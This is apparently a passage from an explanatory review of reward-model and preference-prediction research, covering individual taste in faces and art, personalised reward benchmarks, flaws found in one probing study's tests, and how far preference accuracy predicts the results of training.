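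The students also rated fashion and landscapes, which made it possible to check whether some people are contrarian in general. How closely a person followed the average was moderately consistent across art, fashion and landscapes. But people whose weights were most reversed for art were no more likely than others to have reversed weights for fashion or landscapes. A model that has learned that someone's taste in art is unusual would therefore need that person's judgments of fashion or landscapes before predicting a reversal there.

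### Likes for single items

D3 gave no evidence of item-specific taste that could help with new faces. On London faces absent from training, its correlation was 0.203, compared with 0.441 for D1. The adjustments it had learned for particular faces were useless or harmful for others.

This doesn't show that item-specific tastes are rare. D3 computes its adjustments from the same four numbers as everything else, so it can only represent likes that similar people share. If someone likes a face because it resembles a friend's, that would count as noise in the model. Repeat ratings can limit how much such tastes could contribute. Seven of the 60 judges in the large attractiveness study rated every face twice. Once each judge's average and each face's average were removed, the remainders correlated at only 0.12 between the two rounds. If the noise in the rounds was independent, stable differences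 of every kind made up about 12% of that remainder. Higashi attributes much of the noise to the coarse 1-to-5 scale.

Smells may be a better place to look for item-specific taste. When 55 people rated how pleasant various molecules smelled, the corresponding correlation between repeats was 0.31, so their tastes differed in some stable ways. Yet D1 predicted new people's ratings no better than D0. Item-specific likes would produce this result, but so would too few people or chemical features that describe the molecules poorly. Those features predicted even the average rating of new molecules badly, with a correlation of 0.27.

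### Five judges and 477 paintings

*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about individual taste in art. Five people rated 477 paintings for beauty and for how much they liked them. The researchers trained neural networks on about 140 paintings and tested them on 99 others, treating abstract and representational works separately. The table shows the correlations for the networks trained on ratings.

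| What people rated | Average of all five | One person, trained on that person | One person, trained on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, abstract | 0.649 | 0.404 | 0.359 |
| Liking, abstract | 0.563 | 0.271 | 0.203 |
| Beauty, representational | 0.631 | 0.341 | 0.389 |
| Liking, representational | 0.666 | 0.262 | 0.241 |

Bethi and colleagues conclude that predicting individuals isn't feasible with these data and methods. They blame noisy ratings, differences in taste, and too few examples, and suggest a personal model would need orders of magnitude more data from each person.

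Some of the gap between the first two columns would appear with any model, because averaging five people's ratings reduces the effect of noise and individual taste. Suppose any two people's art ratings have a correlation of 0.2. A model that knew their shared taste perfectly, and nothing else, would have a correlation of √0.2, or about 0.45, with one person's ratings. The same model would have a correlation of √(5 × 0.2 / (1 + 4 × 0.2)), or about 0.75, with the average of five people's ratings.

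The need for far more data is also specific to the method. Each personal network had to learn how 2,048 image features relate to one person's taste from only 140 ratings. D1 learned its axes from hundreds of people and then needed only 20 ratings from a new person to improve its predictions for them. The two studies used different people and paintings, so their correlations aren't directly comparable, but the contrast supports sharing features between judges. For predicting how beautiful a person would find representational works, training on the other four people's ratings worked better than training on that person's own.

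### From ratings to pairs

Apart from the triplets, all of these results are correlations, which are hard to compare with preference accuracy. Higashi provides a closer equivalent by taking pairs of items that a new person rated differently but the population rated almost the same. The score is the share of pairs on which the model ranks the person's favourite higher:

| Material | Population average | Emphasis only (D1) | Direction allowed (D2) |
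|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (London Set) | 51% | 57% | 59% |
| Faces (60 judges) | 54% | 55% | 58% |
| Artworks (LAPIS) | 51% | 62% | 63% |
| Photographs (AADB) | 50% | 66% | 66% |
| Photographs (EVA) | 50% | 56% | 59% |
| Jokes | 50% | 54% | 54% |

These pairs were deliberately chosen as the ones a pooled model is least able to predict, like the pairs that divided Ana and Ben, so accuracy on all pairs would be different. The results also complicate the contrast between faces and art, because allowing a change of direction added two or three points for faces and only one for artworks, the reverse of what the correlations suggest. Higashi ran the London analysis with a slightly different version of the model, which may partly explain the reversal. The study was exploratory, because Higashi settled on the four versions after analysing the first dataset and on the explanation for artworks after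 seeing the results.

None of the pairs contains replies from a language model, and people rated the items one at a time instead of choosing between them. Some judges may well prefer longer replies and others shorter ones, but a dataset of faces or paintings can't show how many differ in this way. The small gains on PRISM don't seem to come from ruling out reversals, because Eldagla and colleagues' model let a judge's weights be positive or negative.

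## How do reward models fare on tests built from diverse preferences?

PRISM records which reply each person picked, but not a verified account of the values and style preferences behind each choice. If a model predicts the wrong reply, it may be wrong about the person's taste, or the person may have picked on a whim. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by constructing preferences instead of collecting them. They start from a stated taste, such as a liking for short replies, then write one reply that suits it and one that doesn't. They know the right answer for that taste in advance, so they don't need repeat judgments to separate taste from noise.

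For the pairs in *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took each stated taste from a real person's question and what that person wanted from an answer. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) used replies in four styles, with a request to suit each one. An earlier benchmark, *EVALUESTEER* by Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), combines profiles of people's values with profiles of their preferred styles.

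| Benchmark's authors | Where the taste is stated | Size | Chance | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | In criteria that the models don't see | 2,830 pairs | 50% | 75.94% |
| Zhou and Li | In the request | 1,097 sets of four replies | 25% | 49.27% |
| Ghate and colleagues | In a written profile | 165,888 comparisons | 50% | Just under 75% |

### Pairs built from personal criteria

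Ma and colleagues took one question per user from LaMP-QA, a dataset for testing personalised answers. Each question comes with about five criteria for a good answer, based on needs the user had stated. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote one reply to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Five people then rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers had unsatisfactory ones rewritten.

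The highest accuracy was 75.94%, achieved by Gemini-3-Flash on questions about lifestyle. It scored 75.51% on society and 72.36% on art. The researchers conclude that reward models struggle with personal preferences. But by default, the models saw only the question and the two replies, not the user's profile, so their scores are little evidence of how well they use personal information.

General quality probably explains part of the above-chance accuracy. The table gives the average ratings, with the reply written to meet the criteria first:

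| Subject | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Personal criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.84 / 1.46 |
| Lifestyle | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.88 / 1.44 |
| Society | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

The rejected replies scored lower on every measure, although Ma and colleagues say that the two replies are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user. The gap is by far the largest on the personal criteria. Some of the gap in helpfulness may reflect the user's taste, since a reply that avoids what someone wanted is less helpful to them. But the rejected replies also scored 0.27 to 0.39 points lower on factuality, which shouldn't depend on taste. The raters may have marked a reply down on everything once they saw that it ignored the criteria, but a real difference in quality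 is at least as plausible.

The researchers suggest a related explanation, that personal criteria overlap with what most people want. In their example, one criterion is communication with a supervisor, and the chosen reply recommends a structured conversation. A reward model could score that reply higher without any information about the user.

The researchers also tested whether style alone could predict the right reply. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" picked the right reply 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the subject. They consider this too low to be a reliable shortcut, but it is well above chance and higher than some reward models scored. Because the classifier was trained on other pairs from the benchmark, its success doesn't show that reward models use the same cues.

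In another check, a language model paraphrased every reply, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. This suggests that the reward models didn't depend on exact wording. However, the accuracies before paraphrasing don't match the main results. One Skywork model scored 62.0% before paraphrasing but averages 68.5% in the main results.

If each judge sees only replies written for that judge, a pooled model can succeed by learning to recognise replies written to please someone. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by having all their constructed judges compare replies from the same set, so that a reply could be right for one judge and wrong for another. Personalized RewardBench has one user per pair and no such conflicts, so a pooled model could in principle score 100%.

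With the criteria in its prompt, Gemini-3-Flash picked the right reply in 97.8% to 99.1% of pairs. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that the models failed to infer. But those criteria are the instructions that Gemini-3-Flash had followed or avoided when writing the replies. The high score shows that the right reply is clear once the criteria are known, but it doesn't show whether anyone could infer the criteria from a user's history. The best possible score for a model that has only the history could be much lower.

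### Adding the user's history

A user's profile in this benchmark consists of ten relevant posts from that person's history. Adding the posts directly to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues also trained a separate model, called a planner, to guess the criteria from the posts. When given these guesses, the reward models were at least as accurate as they were without a profile, and often more accurate.

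The researchers also trained several models on data from Chatbot Arena, with and without a description of each user. One of the methods was GPO, which was designed to learn a group's preferences from a few examples. The table averages accuracy over the three subjects:

| Method | Llama 3B, no description | Llama 3B, with description | Llama 8B, no description | Llama 8B, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
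| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

Descriptions helped in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject with the larger base model, but in only 5 of 15 with the smaller one. A Bradley-Terry model without a description had the best average. Even this version received some information from the user's profile, so the result doesn't clearly favor a pooled model.

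The results also don't show how well VPL and PAL learn from a judge's choices. Each user had only one pair, so the researchers had to give VPL a profile in place of earlier comparisons. They trained PAL to predict each user's mixture of prototypes from five recent posts instead of fitting the mixture to that user's answers.

Ma and colleagues claim that their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be. They used six reward models to choose among 16 replies from a small language model, then to train that language model, and scored the results against the users' criteria. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their ranking when choosing replies and 0.37 with their ranking when used for training. Two older personalised tests had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14.

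With only six models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers point out that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs, but this doesn't increase the number of models in the ranking. The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest average accuracy on the benchmark but came second in both practical tests.

### Four replies and four requests

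Zhou and Li define style by formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each. For every question, language models wrote four replies whose styles differed by at least eight levels in total. A language model then compared the replies and, for each one, wrote a request that it would suit and two paraphrases of that request. In a set about armed robbery, a short, formal reply suits a request for a precise definition for legal documents, and a long, casual reply suits a request for a conversational explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop.

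Because the request states what the user needs, a pooled reward model could again score 100%. But a model can't do well by favouring generally good replies, because each reply is right for one of the four requests and wrong for the other three. A model that always ranked the replies in the same order would score exactly at chance.

For the main score, a model must score the right reply above all three alternatives, which random guessing does 25% of the time. The best of 24 models, Qwen3-235B, scored 49.27% when asked to rank the replies. A much smaller reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 49.16% and had the best accuracy on pairs, at 69.97%. If the three comparisons with the right reply were independent, a model that was 70% accurate on each would win all three only 34% of the time. The actual figure is higher because all three comparisons use the right reply's score, so a high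 score helps in each.

Some results fell well below chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 9.59% when asked to rate each reply from 1 to 10. Ties are probably the main reason, since they are common on a ten-point scale and count as errors. They may also partly explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 46.75% when it ranked the replies but 29.15% when it rated them separately.

Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranked all four replies in the same order for all three versions of a request. Skywork did so 57.95% of the time and Qwen3-235B 16.34%, although their accuracy was almost the same. A model can be consistent without being accurate, since one that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent. One version of Llama 3.1 reached 58.76% consistency with an accuracy of only 31.07%.

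It is unclear how well people would do on this test, because the researchers didn't ask any to choose among the replies. Language models checked whether each request suited its intended reply, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the sets. The automated check used the average score for the four requests in a set, so an ambiguous request could pass if the others were clear. Some apparent errors may therefore be reasonable choices.

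### When values and style conflict

Ghate and colleagues wanted to know whether reward models respond to a user's values, style preferences or both. They constructed 288 users by pairing each of 18 combinations of values with each of 16 style profiles. The combinations of values came from people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs about subjects such as religion, family and politics. The style profiles specify whether the user likes replies to be long or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold.

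For 24 requests from PRISM, GPT-4o wrote replies with contrasting stances and then rewrote them in different styles. The researchers could therefore vary a reply's values and style separately, which is rarely possible with real choices.

The researchers tested six models. Without a user's profile, the best model scored 42%. With the full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best accuracy was just under 75%. Accuracy rose above 99% when the profile contained only the relevant statements, partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes under those conditions. The drop to 75% is still informative because the full profile contained the same relevant statements, so the difficulty was in finding them among the rest and giving them enough weight.

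In some pairs, one reply matched the user's values but not their preferred style, and the other matched the style but not the values. When the instructions didn't specify which mattered more, all six models chose the style match more often than the values match. The average gap was 32.8 percentage points, and the largest was 46.6. The many statements about values might have hidden the relevant one, so the researchers repeated the test with four statements of each kind, and the models still favoured style.

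The researchers chose to count the reply with matching values as correct in these pairs, but they didn't establish that people would prefer it. Someone might prefer a clear answer they disagree with to a long, cold one that shares their views, so a reward model that follows style isn't necessarily making a mistake. Three annotators checked 200 of the replies and found that nearly all expressed the intended values and style, but they didn't test which reply a person with a given profile would pick.

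### Constructed tastes and real judges

Unlike real data, constructed tests let researchers make tastes conflict, vary one quality at a time, and give a model exactly the information it needs. If a model still fails, inconsistent human choices can't be the explanation. Ghate and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how well models can adapt to people, because real situations add complications.

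That is a reasonable expectation for a model's ability to use a profile, but not for its overall accuracy. Real judges agree on many pairs, and a model that ignores their individual tastes can still predict those answers. Such a model can predict far fewer answers on the constructed pairs, because the correct pick for one user is often the wrong one for another.

A constructed judge is also more consistent than a person. Eldagla and colleagues left out pairs on which their constructed judges would have been nearly indifferent. These differences in consistency make scores hard to compare between tests. An accuracy of 75% is about halfway between guessing and a ceiling of 99%, but if real judges' inconsistency lowers the ceiling to 80%, an accuracy of 65% is halfway.

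People's interests also change in ways that constructed users may not reproduce. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared three months of records from real users with an existing set of synthetic users. The real users' interests had an average drift rate of 0.63, against 0.17 for the synthetic users, whose interests changed more abruptly. A fixed profile may therefore be a poor substitute for a person's history, although the study compared interest in subjects, not taste in replies.

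Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions to write pairs of replies that differed in a single quality, then compared how a reward model's features represented each quality. For formatting, the two sets of replies gave nearly the same direction in the features, with a cosine of 0.93 (1 means identical and −1 means opposite). For repetition, the cosine was −0.25, although both sets looked correct when the researchers read them. A reward model could therefore represent a constructed preference for repetition differently depending on which language model wrote the examples.

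A model may also have an advantage on text it helped produce or select. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the replies for Personalized RewardBench and got the highest score, although it may have been the best model tested. Zhou and Li reduced this risk by using seven models to write replies, but one of the models they tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, had helped decide which sets to keep. They acknowledge that the models might rank differently on requests and replies written by people.

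*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) reports that predictors trained on synthetic answers had an average correlation of 0.947 with the rankings of other synthetic answers, but −0.073 with the rankings of real answers from an online platform. Predictors trained on real answers did much better on synthetic answers, at 0.759. The synthetic answers were ranked by an AI's preferences and the real ones by user engagement, so the poor result on real answers can't be attributed to the writing alone. When people compared 134 of the synthetic answers with matching real ones, they preferred the synthetic answer 60.4% of the time, but found it more human-like only 6.7% of the time.

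## Does high accuracy show that values were learned?

A model that picks the reply people prefer 95% of the time has not necessarily learned what they value. The 95% may come from a fault in the test, or the model may be responding to something that merely accompanies what people value, such as a formal tone. Even a perfect ranking can lack information that a developer needs when using the model to train another one.

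### From 95.2% to 64.7%

In Kirin's study of the language model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a linear probe got 61.5% of pairs right, but version 1 of the paper had reported 84.5%. Version 1 also reported 95.2% for the "evaluator", a small neural network that reads the hidden states for both replies. Version 3 gives 64.7% for the evaluator. Kirin didn't retrain it, so the extra 30 points in version 1 came from how it was tested.

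The evaluator takes two replies in order and outputs a score, which is positive when it picks the first. The preferred reply came first or second at random during training, but it always came first in the test. The evaluator had developed a strong bias towards the first reply, which raised its accuracy on this test. When Kirin reran the test in both orders, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. On 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator picked the first reply in both orders.

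Scoring every pair in both orders removes the bias. Write s(c, r) for the score when the chosen reply comes first and s(r, c) for the score when the rejected one does. Then

content part = [s(c, r) − s(r, c)] / 2

order part = [s(c, r) + s(r, c)] / 2.

Suppose the evaluator's score is 1.8 when the preferred reply comes first and 0.7 when it comes second. The evaluator picks the first reply both times. The content part of the score is half the difference, 0.55, and the order part is the average, 1.25. Kirin counts a pair as correct if the content part is positive, which gives the 64.7%. Randomising the order would have given 57.1%, because the order bias would still have outweighed the content on many pairs, making the choice right on about half of them and wrong on the rest.

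Version 1 included a check for order effects. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders. This was a sign that the evaluator was responding to content, but the check couldn't detect the bias because adding the same constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

The bias also affected which checkpoint of the evaluator looked best. Reported accuracy rose from 83.3% after one pass through the training data to 95.2% after two, then fell to 62.4% after five. Version 1 attributed the peak to a well-timed change in the learning rate. When both orders are scored, accuracy has no peak and rises slowly from 63.7% to 65.3%. The order bias was largest after two passes and had vanished after four, so the checkpoint with the highest reported accuracy was also the most biased.

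### Pairs on both sides of the split

The linear probe's 84.5% accuracy had a different cause. Its input is the difference between the hidden states for the two replies. Version 1 made two examples from each pair, preferred minus rejected and rejected minus preferred, then divided the examples between training and test without keeping each pair together. The test set therefore contained mirror images of training examples. Because the probe has no constant term, reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output, so a probe that has memorised one example also gets its mirror image right. When both examples from each pair were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy fell to 61.5%.

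The same mistake made another probe look much worse than it was. That probe takes one reply at a time and labels it preferred or rejected. For 74% of the test replies, the training data included the other reply from the pair, with the same conversation before it and the opposite label. The probe tended to give the test reply the other reply's label, so its accuracy was only 21.75%. Its accuracy is 54.9% when the pairs are kept together.

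These two errors led to a false claim about how the model represents preference. Version 1 argued that Ouro stores preference as a comparison between two replies, because a probe that saw the difference did so much better than one that saw a single reply. But a linear probe can't settle this. If w is its list of weights and h is the list of hidden states for a reply, then

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B,

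so scoring the difference is the same as scoring each reply separately and subtracting. When Kirin used the single-reply probe to rank the same pairs, it scored 60.8%, within a point of the other probe. Nonlinear networks can test the claim properly. One that saw both replies together beat one that scored them separately by 0.7 points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4), which leaves the question open.

### What the corrected score shows

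Faults in a test can also lower a score. Version 2 corrected the order bias and the shared pairs, but it still had the truncation error that made some inputs identical. Correcting this by cutting long conversations from the beginning instead of the end raised the accuracy of a probe on all four passes from 56.5% to 60.6%. Version 2 therefore understated the probe's lead over guessing by about 40%.

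A corrected score can still reflect something as simple as length. Kirin tested this by always picking the longer reply, which was right 51.8% of the time. A regression that used the differences in length and in the overall size of the hidden states reached 52.9%. The probe beat the regression by 8.6 points, so it was using more than these cues. It might still use length by favouring long replies to some requests and short replies to others. Testing that would require pairs of replies of similar length.

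It's hard to say whether 64.7% is good, because the data contain only one judgment per pair, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown. Version 1 claimed that the evaluator beat reward models with accuracies of 72–75%, but Kirin has withdrawn this claim. If the reward models were tested on comparable pairs, people's preferences can be predicted considerably more accurately than the evaluator predicts them.

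A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain some information about what people prefer, but it doesn't show whether the language model uses that information when it writes a reply. The results also all come from one family of models and one dataset.

### When a value comes with a companion

Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that looks for doctors who take time to explain and one that looks for family doctors would both predict every past choice. Their predictions would differ only when the patient needed a specialist.

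Accuracy on ordinary pairs can barely distinguish a model that tracks a value from one that tracks a correlated surface feature. Suppose the value and the feature favour the same option in 90% of pairs, and judges pick the option that fits their value 80% of the time. A model that tracks the value scores 80%. A model that tracks only the surface feature scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. Without a good estimate of the highest achievable accuracy, a developer who saw 74% would have little reason to suspect that the model had learned the feature instead of the value.

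*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed around this problem. The test combines eleven values with 20 contrasts in surface features, such as formal or informal address. Six of the values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and avoiding harm. The other five, such as tradition and security, come from Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values.

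A language model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. In these examples, each value always appears with the same surface feature. For instance, the user always picks an AI agent that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and behaves the same with everyone. The test then swaps the surface features, so that one agent avoids harm but doesn't adapt, and the other corrects errors and does adapt. The model must predict which one the user would pick.

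The generalisation rate is the share of answers that follow the value. A model that always follows the value has a rate of 1, one that always follows the surface feature has a rate of 0, and random guessing gives 0.5. The researchers also tried asking the models to reason before answering, and telling them explicitly to follow the underlying value:

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow the value | Reasoning first |
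|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| All nine | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Every model followed the surface feature more often than the value. Larger models did no better, and in three of five comparisons within a family, the smaller model followed the value more often. The rate of following the value varied more from value to value, from well below average for fidelity and self-improvement to 0.42 for universalism and 0.51 for tradition. Reasoning lowered the rate, apparently because the models' written reasoning often focused on the surface features.

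The number of examples made almost no difference (0.31 with the fewest and 0.30 with the most). We should expect this, because another example in which the value and the feature occur together adds no evidence about which of them matters. For the same reason, a bigger preference dataset with the same overlap wouldn't help.

### Is following the surface feature a mistake?

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested their materials on people in three ways. Raters sorted the selected surface features and the values correctly about 90% of the time, excluding answers at the midpoint of the scale. In 200 trials, people who knew which value a user held predicted the intended choice 91% of the time. In 210 trials, people who knew which value and feature each option should express matched the descriptions to the options 98% of the time.

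These checks are good evidence that the options express what they should, but none of them required people to infer the user's reasons from the examples alone, as the models must. There is therefore no human rate to compare with 0.30. People might not score close to 1, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly. Someone who has watched a user choose adaptive agents forty times could reasonably predict that the user will choose the adaptive one again.

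Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable, and describe the perfect overlap as a worst case. They suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the rates. The rate of 0.30 is therefore better evidence of how models generalize from ambiguous data than of prediction error.

Explicitly telling the models to follow the value removes the ambiguity about their task, but the rate still reached only 0.33. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so they seem to struggle to work out which value is behind a series of choices, which is harder to spot than a surface feature.

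The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they learned about each user from a prompt. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs might behave differently, especially since real values and features rarely overlap perfectly. The finding still fits an earlier result from Ghate and colleagues, in which models followed a user's preferred style over the user's values when the two conflicted. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular companion feature can test for this with the same design, collecting pairs where the feature and the value point to different replies and reporting accuracy on those pairs separately.

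### Human-like similarity and new cases

A model's behavior in a new case depends partly on which earlier cases it treats as similar. Suppose a household robot steals some candy and its owner objects. If the robot represents other thefts as similar to this one, it can avoid them without needing further complaints, but if it groups the theft with other actions involving food, it will learn the wrong lesson.

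Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then chose actions, received their morality ratings as rewards, and estimated the value of each action from the ratings of similar ones. It learned from 25 actions and then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

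The researchers repeated this with similarity judgments from 20 language models. The closer these judgments were to people's, the higher the program's rewards and the fewer immoral actions it chose, both while learning and on new actions. The results were broadly similar when the researchers replaced morality with nine other aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. In a control experiment where the reward was the number of characters in the description, human similarity judgments were not the best guide, so their advantage was specific to what people care about.

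Human-like similarity gave no significant advantage on new actions in one case, when the program had to learn how difficult people found each action. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. Their program learned from ratings averaged over 20 people, so the study shows that human-like representations help with learning shared values, but not whether one person's similarity judgments would help with learning that person's own values.

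The effect was also much weaker when nine language models chose the actions themselves. The correlation between human-like similarity and reward was 0.1, probably because these models almost never chose an immoral action and so had little room to improve.

### Predicting what else a value will change

In a later paper, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, wrote for its models, and trained separate copies of four language models on single values. Some copies each learned from 4,000 preference pairs in which one reply clearly fitted the value better. Only 49 of the values had enough pairs for this method. Other copies learned from examples of replies that fitted the value.

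They then tested each copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. If training on honesty raises a model's score for privacy from 0.40 to 0.55, the effect is 0.25, because training has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. If the score falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the effect is −0.25, because the model has lost a quarter of its original score.

The researchers wanted to predict these effects before training. One approach was to compare written descriptions of the values, assuming that values with similar descriptions would change together, but the rank correlation with the actual effects was only 0.05. A better approach was to compare a model's internal states when its replies supported a value with its states when they opposed it. Values that produced similar differences tended to change together, and the correlation reached 0.45.

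Liu and colleagues put the highest possible correlation at 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but the effects of training aren't. For example, training on honesty may affect privacy more than training on privacy affects honesty. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in ranks, so most of the side effects remain unpredicted.

This limits what a developer can infer from accuracy on pairs about one value. A reward model may rank honest replies correctly, but the developer can't tell from its accuracy what else will change in a language model trained on the same pairs. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories, an effect that a developer couldn't predict from a description of empathy.

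They also found that models held to some combinations of values more firmly than to others. They trained 64 copies of one model, each on six values, and then inserted text that made each copy appear to have already acted against its values. Copies trained on values with similar internal representations were more likely to return to them (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't predict this reliably (0.12).

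These experiments measure how a model acts in written scenarios, as scored by another language model. They don't test whether a model can predict people's choices, but they give a reason to examine internal representations as well as accuracy.

### Equal accuracy, opposite decisions

A reward model that passes all these tests and ranks replies exactly as people do can still produce scores that lead to bad decisions. For example, three replies to a medical question might be harmful, vague but safe, and excellent. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 10. Both rank every pair the same way, so they have the same preference accuracy whoever the judges are.

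A developer has to choose between two language models. The cautious model always writes the vague reply. The risky model writes the excellent reply 40% of the time and the harmful reply 60% of the time.

| | Cautious model's average score | Risky model's average score | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.8 | Cautious |
| Scores of 0, 1 and 10 | 1 | 4 | Risky |

With the first set of scores, the risky model is worth choosing only if it writes the excellent reply more than half of the time, while with the second set, more than 10% of the time is enough. Between 10% and 50%, the two reward models lead to opposite choices, yet they would remain equally accurate on any number of additional preference pairs. Asking judges to choose between gambles could show which scores fit their values better, but preference datasets compare finished replies.

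Reinforcement learning constantly involves this kind of choice, because it adjusts a language model to raise the average score of the replies it might write. Best-of-n sampling, a simpler use of a reward model, avoids the problem. The language model writes n replies, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so the two reward models would always pick the same reply.

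A log score could distinguish the two reward models, because they make different predictions about how consistently judges will pick the excellent reply over the vague one. But judges can consistently prefer one reply even when the difference is trivial, so even well-calibrated reward scores may be the wrong ones for weighing a gamble.

### Accuracy and the results of training

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of using it. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each one in turn as true human preference and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much using the copy improved a language model, as scored by the "true" reward model.

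The rank correlation between accuracy and this improvement was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, although many researchers would call it moderate or strong. They argue more convincingly that reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results, so accuracy predicted individual results poorly.

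Calibration was a much worse guide, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This may be because stretching all the scores changes how well calibrated a reward model is but doesn't change which reply has the highest score.

The choice of test pairs also mattered. The most informative pairs for best-of-n sampling compared a middling reply with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a good reply with a middling one, probably because PPO changes the language model more, so that most of its replies are near the top of the range. A test full of easy pairs, each with one bad reply, could therefore miss the errors that matter most in reinforcement learning.

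A simple model of error helps to explain why accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Let d be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true reward. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π.

On average, d is also the share of an apparent gain that is real. With d = 0.5, a reply that scores two points above the mean is actually one point above it. An accuracy of 65% corresponds to d = 0.21, 75% to d = 0.5, and 90% to d = 0.90.

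If all errors were independent noise, a developer could use accuracy to predict how much improvement to expect, and choosing replies with higher scores would always bring some real gain. In the experiments, that was nearly true for one choice of "true" reward model. For another, the true reward fell for almost every copy as selection became more intense, although some of these copies were about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, so some of the errors must have been systematic, with selection favouring replies that the copy overrated.

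The experiment has no human judges, and its reward models differ only in how many training labels the researchers reversed. Real reward models also differ in size, design and data, which could make accuracy more or less informative.

### Later evidence

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on the preferences of a different reward model, and had visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on which replies were better. After 12,190 votes, they checked which measurements of the reward models had predicted the results. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted them best, with a correlation of 0.77.

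This supports using accuracy, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only nine models. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measurements before naming the best one. They used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs, and note that PPO, which keeps scoring new replies, may exploit a reward model's errors more.

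The same experiment shows that the choice of test matters. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard test for reward models, correlated negatively with the human votes. The researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left little variation for it to predict, but a negative correlation is still a bad result. Training with four of the nine reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, produced language models that people rated slightly below the original Llama model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

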